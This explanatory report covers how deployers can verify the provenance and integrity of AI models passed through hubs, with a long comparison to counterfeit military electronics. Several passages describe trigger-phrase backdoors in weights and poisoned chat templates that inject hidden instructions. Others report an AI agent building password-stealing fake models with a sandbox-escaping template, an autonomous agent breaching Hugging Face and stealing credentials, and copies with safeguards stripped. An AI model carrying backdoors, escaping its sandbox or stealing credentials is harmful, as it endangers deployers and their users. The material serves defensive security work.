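# Verifying the provenance and integrity of AI models passed through supply chains

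## How an AI model reaches its deployer and what must be checked

An AI model is software whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers learned in training, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A modern language model has billions of weights. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over a network. Others publish them, and anyone can then download the open-weight model, change it and publish the result. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) defines the resulting AI supply chain as the "end-to-end ecosystem of upstream and downstream actors" who publish, find, reuse and govern models.

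The deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use at the end of the supply chain, must decide whether to trust it. The deployer needs to know the model's provenance, meaning who made it, from what, and through whose hands it passed. It also needs some assurance of integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the model since a stated point. Both are hard to check by opening the model file, because the weights are long tables of numbers with nothing visible to distinguish a sound model from a doctored one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models go through many stages of modification and redistribution more often than closed ones do, often across jurisdictions. A single party along the way can add harmful behaviour, and it is then harder to determine who is responsible.

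### Model hubs

Many of these hand-overs happen on a model hub, a public site where people upload and download models. Hugging Face has been the main hub worldwide since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). The security researcher Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026 (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Hugging Face's own analysis in August had put the number at 2.96 million, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

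Much of what the hub offers comes from third parties the deployer has never heard of. Alibaba's Qwen is the family of open-weight models that others most often build on. The AI Wire reports that the hub held 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on one's own machines, and that Qwen itself had published 54 of them. According to the same August analysis, quoted by Constellation Research, only Qwen and Google were larger sources of derived models than Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train builds.

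The number of derived models is uncertain. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models built on Qwen in August and more than 170,000 by the end of November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own August figure as over 300,000. Any such count is unreliable partly because uploaders declare a model's ancestry themselves, and most declare none. Of the 1,922,385 Hugging Face models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% have a declared base model and 7.1% have declared training datasets. Some of the models without a declared base model were trained from scratch, but a deployer cannot tell which ones from the empty field.

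### A bank and its model

Suppose a bank wants software to draft replies to customers' complaints. A developer has put an open-weight model on a hub, with a report of its scores on tests of accuracy and refusal of harmful requests. A contractor downloads the model, trains it further on letters about banking and uploads the result. A volunteer neither of them knows then uploads a 4-bit copy of the contractor's version to fit on a cheaper graphics card. The bank pays a hosting company to run the volunteer's copy, and its risk committee approves the project based on the developer's report.

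| Hand-over | What the next party receives | What has changed since the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to hub | Weight files, tokenizer, chat template, configuration, sometimes loading code, model card, evaluation report | Nothing, if the developer tested the files it released |
| Contractor to hub | The same kinds of file, with new weights and a new model card | The weights; perhaps the template |
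| Volunteer to hub | One GGUF file that holds nearly everything, and a short model card | The precision of the weights and the file format; perhaps the tokenizer settings |
| Hosting company to bank | Answers over a network, and the name of a model | Whatever the host chose to load |
| Developer to bank | The evaluation report | Nothing: it still describes the original |

The weights take up nearly all the space in such a package, but the small files around them also shape what the model does. The tokenizer cuts text into the numbered units that the model reads. The chat template is a short program that combines the customer's words, the bank's instructions and any earlier replies into the exact text the model receives. The configuration lists the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers, which a program needs to load the weights correctly. It can also point to loading code, which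 is ordinary Python that runs on the downloader's machine. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake fine-tuned model that used loading code to run the attacker's program before any weights loaded, if the downloader had allowed such code. Whoever uploads the files also writes the model card, the page that describes the model.

The file format determines where these pieces are stored. A GGUF file contains, in order, a header, a table of metadata that includes the chat template, a table listing the blocks of weights, and the weights. Models in Safetensors and PyTorch, two other common formats, keep the template in a separate file. In either case, a bank that compared only the weights with the contractor's would miss a changed template. Düzgün explains that a template can add instructions to a conversation without the user ever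 seeing them.

### What fine-tuning and quantization do to the weights

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. For each batch of examples, the training program measures how far the model's output is from the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The resulting model, also called a fine-tune, can differ from its parent in ways the contractor never intended. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released. So a contractor who fine-tuned a model only on banking letters might have weakened the refusals measured in the developer's report.

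Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each, so a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes; at 4 bits it takes a little over four. A common method divides the weights into blocks and gives each block a scale. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.137 is rounded to the nearest available value, 7 × 0.02 = 0.14. The file stores the 7, and the model computes with 0.14. Errors of this size are often harmless, but there are many of them, and they depend on choices that the person making the copy may not write down. One choice is whether to guide the rounding with an importance matrix, a set of statistics gathered by running sample text through the model, to keep errors small where they matter most. Two volunteers can start from the same fine-tuned model, both label the result "4-bit", and publish different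 files.

### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. In practice, changing any bit of the file changes the hash. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters however large the file is, so the bank can compare a file of several gigabytes with the one the volunteer published by comparing two lines of text. The comparison is only as reliable as the published hash, because an attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash beside it.

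A digital signature addresses that weakness. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature for given data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check ties the file to a key, but it doesn't establish that the key belongs to the company named on the model card. People can also sign statements about an artifact, such as how it was made or how it scored on a test. These signed statements are called attestations.

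When the model runs on somebody else's computer, the bank has no file to hash. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a part that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and that can sign a statement of what software it is running. In remote attestation, that hardware proves to the bank what it has loaded.

### Five questions

With these terms in hand, the bank's problem comes apart into five questions.

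1. Are these the bytes that the named party released?
2. Is this copy faithful to its stated source?
3. Is the service running this model?
4. Does the report describe this model?
5. Was the source trustworthy to begin with?

Answering one of these five questions well does little to answer the others. There are also five kinds of problem: impostor, alteration, substitution, false paperwork and dishonest maker. They do not correspond one to one with the questions. Buyers of electronic parts face an equivalent of each problem.

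To check whether a file is genuine, the bank must decide whose release it should match, because the developer, the contractor and the volunteer each released different files. A valid signature from the volunteer shows that the volunteer released this file, but not that it derives from the contractor's work. An impostor skips the chain and publishes under a borrowed identity. In May 2026, a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a real OpenAI release, copied its model card nearly word for word and included a program that stole data from Windows machines; it showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Counterfeit chips bearing a respected maker's logo are the equivalent in electronics.

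Alteration means changing a genuine file after its release. This could happen at the hub, among other places. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production environment and stolen internal credentials. The company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported. A deployer who relies only on the hub to confirm that a file is genuine is also relying on that finding.

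Faithfulness is harder to check than genuineness because the copy is supposed to differ from its source. The hash of the volunteer's 4-bit file will never match the hash of the contractor's 16-bit file. The bank needs to know whether the volunteer only rounded the weights or also made other changes. It also needs to check the contractor's claim to have fine-tuned the developer's model, because the contractor may have started from something else.

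Even a faithful copy of a model can be useless. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 code-writing builds from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision builds of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every weight matched the published files, which showed that rounding had ruined them rather than corruption. All seven builds used roughly two or three bits per weight and came from models with at most four billion weights, so the bank's 4-bit copy is less likely to have this fault. But a bank that checked only whether its copy was faithful would not have noticed the problem.

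When a hosting company runs the model, the bank sees only its answers. The host might load a smaller model, or a more heavily compressed copy of the right one, and keep the savings in running costs. Serving a different model from the one the customer was promised is called model substitution. It is similar to an electronics distributor filling an order for military-grade parts with commercial-grade ones. A correct hash of the file on the hub does not rule out substitution, because the bank cannot see whether the host loaded that file.

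The bank's evaluation report may accurately describe the wrong model. The developer tested the original at full precision, with its own chat template. The contractor has since retrained it and the volunteer has rounded it, and nobody has repeated the tests. The mismatch can also be deliberate. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 carried tags saying their safeguards had been removed. A developer's figures for refusing harmful requests would be badly wrong for such a copy. A seller who knowingly presents such a report as describing the model for sale, or who makes up the scores, is supplying false paperwork. Electronics buyers face the same problem with forged certificates and falsified test data. A subtler form is the special sample, where the maker prepares one item to pass a test and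 sells something different. With a model, the maker submits one set of weights to the evaluator and ships another.

All four checks depend on the source being honest. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in seven other countries, says that hashes and signatures verify the integrity of training data only against the source, so they miss any change made before publication. The same is true of weights. A dishonest developer could train in a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so that the bank's model would handle complaints normally until a letter contained a certain phrase. The developer would sign the file with its real key, the volunteer would round the weights faithfully, the host would run exactly that copy, and an evaluator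 who never tried the phrase would report good scores. The equivalent in electronics is an authentic manufacturer that builds a defect into its products at its own factory, so the logo, seal and delivery records are all real.

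## Counterfeit electronic parts: inspection, traceability and buying rules

Electronics buyers have dealt with fake or altered parts and false paperwork for decades. Two investigations in 2011 and 2012 documented the US military's experience unusually well by examining how fake chips reach its aircraft and missiles. The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned contractors and traced parts back through their sellers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, posed as a buyer.

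### What counts as counterfeit

Counterfeit parts include genuine chips sold under false pretences as well as copies. A recycled part is a used chip taken off an old circuit board and sold as new. A re-marked part carries a false label, such as a military part number on a commercial chip that tolerates less heat and cold. An overproduced part comes from a contract factory that made more chips than the designer ordered and sold the surplus itself. A clone is a copy of somebody else's design. An out-of-specification part failed its maker's tests and should have been scrapped. A falsely documented part comes with forged certificates of origin or testing, though the chip itself may be good.

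A chip can fall into several of these categories at once. Recycled chips usually need new markings, and re-marking leaves scratches and residue that an inspector can find. An overproduced chip may be physically identical to an authorised one, so only the factory's production records would reveal it.

Organisations also define "counterfeit" differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. The Senate hearing record, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012), contains several definitions. The Pentagon and its contractors include used parts sold as new. The Missile Defense Agency counts a part as counterfeit whether or not the seller knew it was misrepresented. Raytheon, a large contractor, also includes parts falsely claimed to have been tested.

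Thomas Sharpe of SMT Corp., a parts distributor with an affiliated test laboratory, described to the committee a 2008 visit to Shantou in southern China. Sharpe saw mounds of scrap circuit boards, along with used chips that workers had washed in a river and left on the bank to dry. Counterfeiters sand off a chip's old markings, often coat the top to hide the sanding ("black topping"), and print new markings. Sharpe's interpreter said that local buyers at the market in nearby Shenzhen knowingly chose fakes to save 70% and accepted that up to 15% of them might not work.

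### Obsolete parts and brokers

A chip may be in production for 18 months, while the weapon that uses it may stay in service for 18 years or longer. Defence and civil aerospace together account for less than 1.5% of semiconductor sales, according to L-3 Communications, another contractor, so these industries have little power to keep a production line open. Once the maker stops producing a chip, a contractor can redesign the circuit, pay somebody to reproduce the part, or look for old stock.

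Independent distributors, or brokers, hold much of the old stock. Unlike an authorised distributor, which gets parts from the maker under an agreement, a broker buys from anyone, including other brokers, factories with a surplus and recyclers. The Missile Defense Agency had found about 1,300 counterfeit parts in seven incidents since 2006, all of which came through unauthorised distributors. Its inspectors visited 51 such distributors and rated 61% of them a moderate or high risk because of poor accounting, inaccurate stock records or weak proof of where the parts came from.

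### GAO's test purchases

*DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how GAO investigators tested what a buyer looking for hard-to-find military parts on the internet would receive. They invented a company with an owner, employees, a website and an entry in the federal register of contractors, then applied to join three online trading platforms. One platform admitted the company without all the documents it had asked for, another admitted it after receiving the documents and some invented business references, and the third refused. None of the platforms contacted the references.

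The investigators then asked for quotes on new parts in original packaging. Of the 396 vendors that responded, 334 were in China, 25 in the United States and 37 elsewhere. GAO bought 16 parts, each time choosing the first vendor among the cheapest that gave enough information to complete a purchase. All 16 parts came from China, supplied by 13 vendors.

Seven of the orders were for genuine part numbers that were obsolete or rare. Another five were for genuine part numbers with a manufacturing date after the maker had stopped producing the part. SMT Corp. tested the parts from these twelve orders and judged all of them "suspect counterfeit". This is the strongest term a laboratory can use, because by industry convention only the manufacturer can declare a part counterfeit. The last four orders were for part numbers that did not exist. GAO received 40 offers to supply them, and vendors filled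 all four orders. GAO later made up a part number that resembled no real one, and a vendor offered to supply that too.

GAO warned against using its sample to estimate how common fakes are, even though all sixteen parts it bought were fake. It chose among the cheapest offers, which favours counterfeiters. Nine of the orders were for parts that could not exist, so an honest vendor could only have refused them. Only the other seven, for obsolete or rare parts, could have produced genuine goods, and none did. The purchases do show that a buyer with invented credentials could easily get onto these platforms, and that many vendors there would sell anything the buyer asked for.

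### What the laboratory tests caught

SMT Corp. had nine tests available. Inspectors checked the parts by eye for scratches, mismatched colours and bent legs, the metal contacts that join a chip to its board. They wiped some with mineral spirits and alcohol to see whether the markings came off, and with acetone to lift any coating. A harsher chemical called Dynasolve attacks coatings that resist acetone. X-ray images show the size of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit, and the wires around it. X-ray fluorescence identifies the chemical elements in the metal of the legs. A scanning electron microscope reveals sanding marks too fine to see by eye. The laboratory also measured the package, tested whether the legs would take solder, and cut or dissolved some packages to read the markings on the die.

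Four of the purchases went through all nine tests. The table shows three of those purchases, two of a multiplexer (a chip that lets a system check several signals at one point) and one of a memory chip.

| Test | Multiplexer, obsolete | Multiplexer, impossible date | Memory chip, impossible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by eye | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Solvents | Failed | Failed | Failed |
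| Dynasolve | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Electron microscope | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| X-ray image | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| X-ray fluorescence | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Package dimensions | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Soldering | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Opening the package | Failed | Failed | Passed |

The obsolete multiplexer looked normal under X-rays, and its legs were made of the right metals, but the solvent Dynasolve uncovered traces of a different manufacturer's name and part number. The memory chip's die was consistent with the genuine part, so even opening the package revealed nothing wrong. Worn-off markings and a sanded surface showed that the chip was counterfeit, and the manufacturer confirmed that it had last shipped the part in 2003, four years before the date on the samples.

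All three of these purchases passed X-ray fluorescence, but others failed it. The legs on both samples of an obsolete voltage regulator contained no lead, although the military specification requires at least 3%. Another memory chip had a competitor's die inside. The laboratory ran 93 tests across the twelve purchases, and the fakes passed 44 of them.

Visual inspection found something suspicious in all twelve parts. But a careful look is not enough on its own, because counterfeiters adjust to whatever buyers check. In 2009, SMT Corp. reported a new coating that survived acetone, and in June 2011 it reported a way of removing markings without recoating. It released details of a third technique, for ceramic packages, in November 2011, the day before the hearing. The tests can also make genuine parts look counterfeit, since solvents strip the markings from some of them.

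### The Senate inquiry

The committee asked a number of large contractors and testing companies for every suspected counterfeit they had found over two years. They reported about 1,800 cases covering roughly a million parts. Staff traced about 100 of the cases back through the supply chain, and more than 70% led to China. Most of the others led to known resale points for Chinese parts in Britain and Canada. These figures include only the counterfeits that this selection of companies noticed.

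In one of the cases, L-3 Display Systems bought memory chips for cockpit displays, which show pilots engine status, fuel, location and warnings. The chips bore Samsung's name and came from Hong Dark Electronic Trade in Shenzhen through Global IC Trading Group, a Californian distributor. Hong Dark had picked 18 chips and sent them to the distributor for testing. They passed as authentic, and Hong Dark then sold 10,000 more for L-3's use. L-3's procedures at the time let it accept these without further testing.

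In June 2010 one of the chips failed on a military aircraft. By November L-3 Display Systems had noticed the chip's failure rate on its display units rise from 8.5% to 27%. It sent the failed chip and others from the same lot to a laboratory, which found black-topped surfaces. By then L-3 had installed chips from the lot in more than 500 display units, including units for the C-27J, a transport aircraft then flying in Afghanistan.

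In December L-3 Display Systems warned its direct customer, the Italian company Alenia, and filed a report in a shared government database. Alenia did not pass the warning on to the prime contractor, which was another division of L-3. L-3 Display Systems did not tell that division either, because it had no procedure for doing so. The Air Force did not find out until 19 September 2011, one day before the committee's staff were due to meet its C-27J office.

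L-3 had also been slow to look into the supplier. In 2009 it had found a different counterfeit chip from Hong Dark, by accident, when a company re-coating the chips' legs had problems with them. Those chips had also come with a test report in which they were listed as authentic. In November 2010 Global IC warned L-3 about a third batch, which L-3 set aside but did not test for almost a year. L-3 did not ask how much else Hong Dark had sold it until the committee's staff raised the matter. It had bought about 28,000 parts in nearly 30 shipments, and at least 14,000 of them were already suspect. ChinaFile's *China Top Source Counterfeit US Military Electronics* reported that the Air Force suspended Hong Dark in January 2012, by which time the total had reached about 84,000 suspect components.

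The companies disagreed with the chip makers about how dangerous the parts were. L-3 told the committee that its records showed no abnormal failures on the C-27J, and that heat and vibration tests before delivery catch bad components. A Boeing engineer said that many used parts are as reliable as new ones. Samsung replied that "one cannot expect such parts to function properly, or at all". Xilinx, whose chips counterfeiters had recycled for a Boeing aircraft, said that such a part might work at first but that it would be "next to impossible" to predict how much life it had left. Testing before delivery shows only that a part works when tested, not how long it will last. L-3's service records were also weak evidence, because the Air Force had received only 11 of the aircraft.

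### How many parts to test

Some tests destroy the part or take too long to run on a whole shipment, so buyers test a sample. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a large lot is fake. A part picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* parts picked at random are all genuine with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one fake is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

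If 5% of a lot is fake, a sample of 59 parts has just over a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of including at least one fake. For the same chance, the buyer would need to test 299 parts if 1% are fake and 2,995 if 0.1% are. A clean sample doesn't prove that the whole lot is genuine. A shipment of 10,000 chips with 500 fakes would pass a 59-part test about one time in twenty. SMT Corp. usually examines only two parts under its electron microscope, and at a 5% rate the chance that either is fake is under 10%.

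The formula also assumes that the test detects every fake. If it detects only half of them, the effective rate falls from 5% to 2.5% and the buyer needs 119 samples instead of 59. GAO's purchases suggest that missed fakes are a problem for any single test, but less so when several tests are used together.

Counterfeiters mostly exploit another assumption, that the buyer picks samples at random. If a quarter of L-3's 10,000 chips had been fake, a random sample of 18 would have had a more than 99% chance of including at least one fake. But the supplier chose the 18, so they revealed nothing about the rest. Many chips come on long reels, and buyers often test a few from the beginning, middle and end. The committee described how a counterfeiter can buy one genuine reel, cut it up and splice the pieces into those places on several reels of fakes. A buyer of model weights avoids the sampling problem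 because a hash covers every bit of a file.

The calculation can also fail if the tester takes shortcuts. BAE Systems hired Tandex Test Labs to find about 300 Xilinx chips for the ice detectors on the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft and to check them for signs of counterfeiting. Tandex checked the first 50 but sent the other 250 or so unchecked. The problem came to light in December 2009, when one of the chips fell out of its socket and rattled around inside the detector.

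### Authorised sources and traceability

Avoiding brokers removes much of the need for testing. In June 2009 the Missile Defense Agency told its contractors to buy only from original manufacturers and authorised distributors. A contractor that can't do so must show that no authorised source has the part, get the agency's approval and test what it buys. L-3 cut its list of approved independent distributors from 16 to 4 by May 2011. The aerospace industry also wrote common standards: AS5553 for manufacturers that buy parts, AS6081 for distributors and AS6171 for test methods.

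When a contractor has to use a broker, it can ask for traceability, meaning a record of every sale back to the maker. The Senate staff reconstructed such a record for transistors in the night-vision system of a Navy helicopter and found six sellers before Raytheon. A Shenzhen company sold them to a British distributor, which sold them to a distributor in California, which sold them to a broadcasting company in Massachusetts. The broadcaster sent them to a recycler among 72 pounds of surplus labelled as scrap. The recycler thought the packaging looked original and sold the transistors as new to a Texas subcontractor, which built them into filters for Raytheon.

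Raytheon already required its suppliers to get permission before buying outside authorised channels, but the subcontractor had not asked. Raytheon also collects written statements that parts are authentic, though its supply-chain chief, Vivek Kamath, conceded in written testimony that these protect the company only if the supplier has reliable information and is committed to avoiding counterfeits. Honest sellers can pass on a false history that they never checked. Even a perfect record tracing a part to its real maker would not show whether the maker had falsified its test data.

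Inspectors can also ask the maker, whose shipping records helped identify several of GAO's fakes. US customs officers once had more freedom to do this. Before 2000 they sent suspect chips to the trademark owner, and from 2000 to 2008 they sent photographs of the outside. Toohey (2011), testifying for American chip makers, said a customs policy was by then undermining this cooperation and unintentionally helping counterfeits enter the country.

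Physical marking is meant to let people check a part's origin without paperwork. In August 2012 the distributor AERI reported that the Defense Department had made DNA marking of microcircuits mandatory. The mark is an ink containing a DNA sequence that a laboratory can recognise later. It identifies whoever applied it, so if a distributor marked the part instead of the maker, the mark doesn't show where the distributor got it.

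### US defence contract rules

Congress acted within two months of the hearing. Section 818 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012* (U.S. Congress, 2011) required the Pentagon to revise its procurement rules to make contractors detect and avoid counterfeit electronics. ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics trade, summarises the main duties. Contractors and subcontractors at every level must buy from trusted suppliers whenever possible. Anyone with reason to suspect that a part is counterfeit must report it to the authorities and to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a shared Pentagon-run database. The Act also made it a crime to traffic intentionally in counterfeit military goods.

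The duty to report addressed a dispute exposed at the hearing. BAE told Boeing in January 2010 that the chips in the P-8A's ice detectors were unacceptable for use, but Boeing did not tell the Navy until August 2011. Boeing's programme manager argued that the company had bought the airframe from its commercial division, whose approved procedures call for telling a customer about a faulty part only if it affects safety or needs maintenance. The Navy held that Boeing had to report any counterfeit immediately.

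Congress also changed who pays for counterfeit parts. Replacing suspect memory devices in the computers of THAAD, a missile-defence interceptor, had cost nearly $2.7 million, and the committee's chairman complained that taxpayers had paid. The 2012 Act stopped contractors from charging the government for counterfeit parts or for replacing them. This gives contractors a reason to test parts before installing them, but it may also discourage them from looking for fakes they have already installed. Congress made a limited exception the following year and widened it in the Act for 2016. The Act for 2017 replaced "trusted suppliers" with suppliers that meet anti-counterfeiting requirements.

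### Incident databases and whether the rules worked

One dishonest seller can supply many buyers. VisionTech Components sold imported fakes to more than 1,000 between 2006 and 2010. A shared database such as GIDEP lets the first buyer who notices a fake warn the others, but only if buyers file reports. Companies submitted only 271 reports of suspect counterfeits to GIDEP in 2009 and 2010, while the Senate committee counted 1,800 cases in the same two years, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components*. Since December 2019, the general federal procurement rules, not only those for defence, have required contractors to report certain counterfeit or suspect parts to GIDEP.

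ERAI publishes the most regular figures. It recorded 768 suspect parts in 2022 and 786 in 2023. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* gives a count of 1,055 for 2024, the highest since 2015. Akhoundov calls this a 25% increase, but the increase from 786 is 34%, so ERAI may have revised its 2023 figure. A single batch of counterfeit fan assemblies reported by the US government made "other" the largest category in 2024. The total fell in 2025, and ERAI's *2025 Annual Report* describes a return to the usual mix of programmable logic, analogue, microprocessor and memory chips.

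We can't tell from these numbers whether the rules reduced counterfeiting. They go up when there are more fakes, but also when buyers test or report more, and the law required contractors to do both. ERAI counts merely faulty parts along with suspected counterfeits, whereas the Department of Energy (2025) excluded ordinary defects when it analysed its own incident records from 2004 to July 2025. An earlier Commerce Department survey of 387 companies and organisations counted 9,356 counterfeit incidents in 2008, far more than any recent ERAI total, but it asked companies what they had found rather than what they had chosen to report. None of these sources describes a repeat of GAO's purchases after the rules took effect, which would have been a more direct test.

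The problem persists. Ten years after the Senate report, Losey and Gould (2022), in *Fake parts*, found the Pentagon still developing new tests and renewing its emphasis on reporting. Current parts are faked as well as obsolete ones. Parts still available through authorised distributors are "not significantly less likely" to be suspect, according to Supply Chain Connect's *ERAI's Annual Counterfeit Parts Report* (2025). Buyers also go to brokers for current parts, to save money or to avoid a long wait at the authorised distributor, so the finding does not mean that authorised distributors sell fakes.

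Shortages make this more common. Smith's *2024 Numbers Crunch* describes purchasing staff who turn to unfamiliar online sellers under pressure from their customers. In November 2026, demand from the AI industry was again pushing manufacturers to buy outside official channels, according to Evertiq's interview *HTV Alter Technology's Klaudia Cyzio on component shortages and grey market* (2026). HTV Alter Technology tests components, so it has an interest in the warning.

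## Scanning model files for hidden code and impostors

Scanning a model's files before loading them is the nearest equivalent to chip inspection. A scanner reads the files without running the model and looks for programs or traces of known attacks. Hugging Face scans every upload in several ways. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists a search for known malware, a check for files that run code on loading, and scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog.

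### How a model file can carry a program

The riskiest format is pickle, Python's way of saving data, which older PyTorch model files use. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and some of them tell Python to call a function. In a legitimate file, these functions recreate the tables of weights. A malicious file can call one that starts another program while the model is loading, before the user has asked it anything. heise online's *Hugging Face* points out that Hugging Face's own documentation warns of the risk. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block such calls by default.

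Pickle scanners search for calls to functions on a list of dangerous ones, an approach that the security company ReversingLabs says is not enough. Researchers at Checkmarx found functions that could run code but were missing from the list in Picklescan, Hugging Face's tool. ReversingLabs also found damaged malicious pickle files that Picklescan could not scan properly. These files can still harm the user, because Python carries out the instructions in order and may reach the malicious ones before the fault.

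The problem persisted in March 2026, when *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) described a fake model consisting of a single 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. Loading the file gave an attacker remote control of the machine. It had been on Hugging Face for three days, and each scanner had either reported no issue or not yet run.

The safetensors format removes this risk. A safetensors file has a header that lists each table of weights and its position, followed by the weights themselves, so it contains no instructions to run. GGUF files contain no loading instructions either, although huntr's *GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes bugs in GGUF readers that let a malformed file run code.

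Safe weight files don't help if the repository also includes custom loading code. Some models need such code because their design is too new for the standard libraries. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, is supposed to run it only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting.

In 2026 researchers found several ways around that safeguard. In June Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a model's configuration file run code even with the setting switched off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) reported that the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x.

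Another company, Zafran Security, found three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, traces all three to one design mistake. The library checked for custom code at one step and loaded it at another, so an attacker could make the check miss code that the library then ran. One flaw required the attacker to change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. Hugging Face fixed all three in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Older versions could still run custom code even if the deployer had set the library to refuse it.

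The chat template is another program that comes with the model. Düzgün explains that most software for running GGUF models gives the template no access to the operating system, but the template can still slip instructions into the conversation.

Finally, a model file can contain data that software ignores. The header and tables of a GGUF file determine where the weights end, and an attacker can append a whole program after that point without affecting how the model works. The safetensors loader rejects a file with any leftover bytes. Attackers can also hide data in the least significant bits of the weights, as the EvilModel project demonstrated in 2021. A program hidden in either place does nothing until something else extracts and runs it.

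| Hiding place | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that run on loading | Yes, unless the loader blocks them | No | No |
| Custom loading code in the repository | Yes, if the user allows it | Yes, if the user allows it | Not run by llama.cpp and similar programs |
| Chat template | In a separate file | In a separate file | Inside the model file |
| Unread space | Yes | No | Yes, after the weights |
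| Least significant bits of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Fake models

Attackers used custom loading code in two campaigns that security companies uncovered in autumn 2026. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. Anyone who allowed the loading code to run got a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and some versions also opened the server to remote control.

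The most popular of these repositories had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog missed it because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, while the attack was in ordinary Python code. Pluto found the first wave through backup files the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, then removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

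Pluto cautioned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which would be very little for thousands of servers mining for weeks.

JFrog found fake models built by an AI agent, according to ThreatRoundup. On 24 November the agent, called ARTEX and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, published a supposed fine-tune of a Llama model that was really a program for stealing passwords and keys. The agent had put the program in custom loading code and two pickle files, and had added a chat template designed to escape the restricted environment it runs in. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the pickle files and the template by default, but they still run the custom loading code if the user has allowed it.

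Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the fake on its own machine, and the program posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second fake that had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

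A much simpler check, comparing the file's size with the model's claimed number of weights, would have exposed some of these fakes. A model with one billion 16-bit weights takes up about two gigabytes, so a 10-kilobyte file can't contain one. A small file looks less odd when it poses as a tiny test model, which may be why Pluto's attacker chose that disguise.

An impostor can also publish a working model that contains no malicious code. A malware scan won't flag it, so the deployer has to check who owns the account. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) advises starting from the developer's official website and following its link to the hub, since anyone can put a well-known model's name in a repository's title. It also warns that download counts and likes don't prove a repository is genuine. The fake OpenAI release was among the hub's top trending repositories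 when HiddenLayer found it in May.

### Poisoned chat templates

Fogel and colleagues tested how much an attacker could achieve by changing only the chat template. Their poisoned template produces the same text as the original unless the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. When it does, the template adds a hidden instruction before the original text, where the operator's instructions normally go. This creates a backdoor without changing the model's weights.

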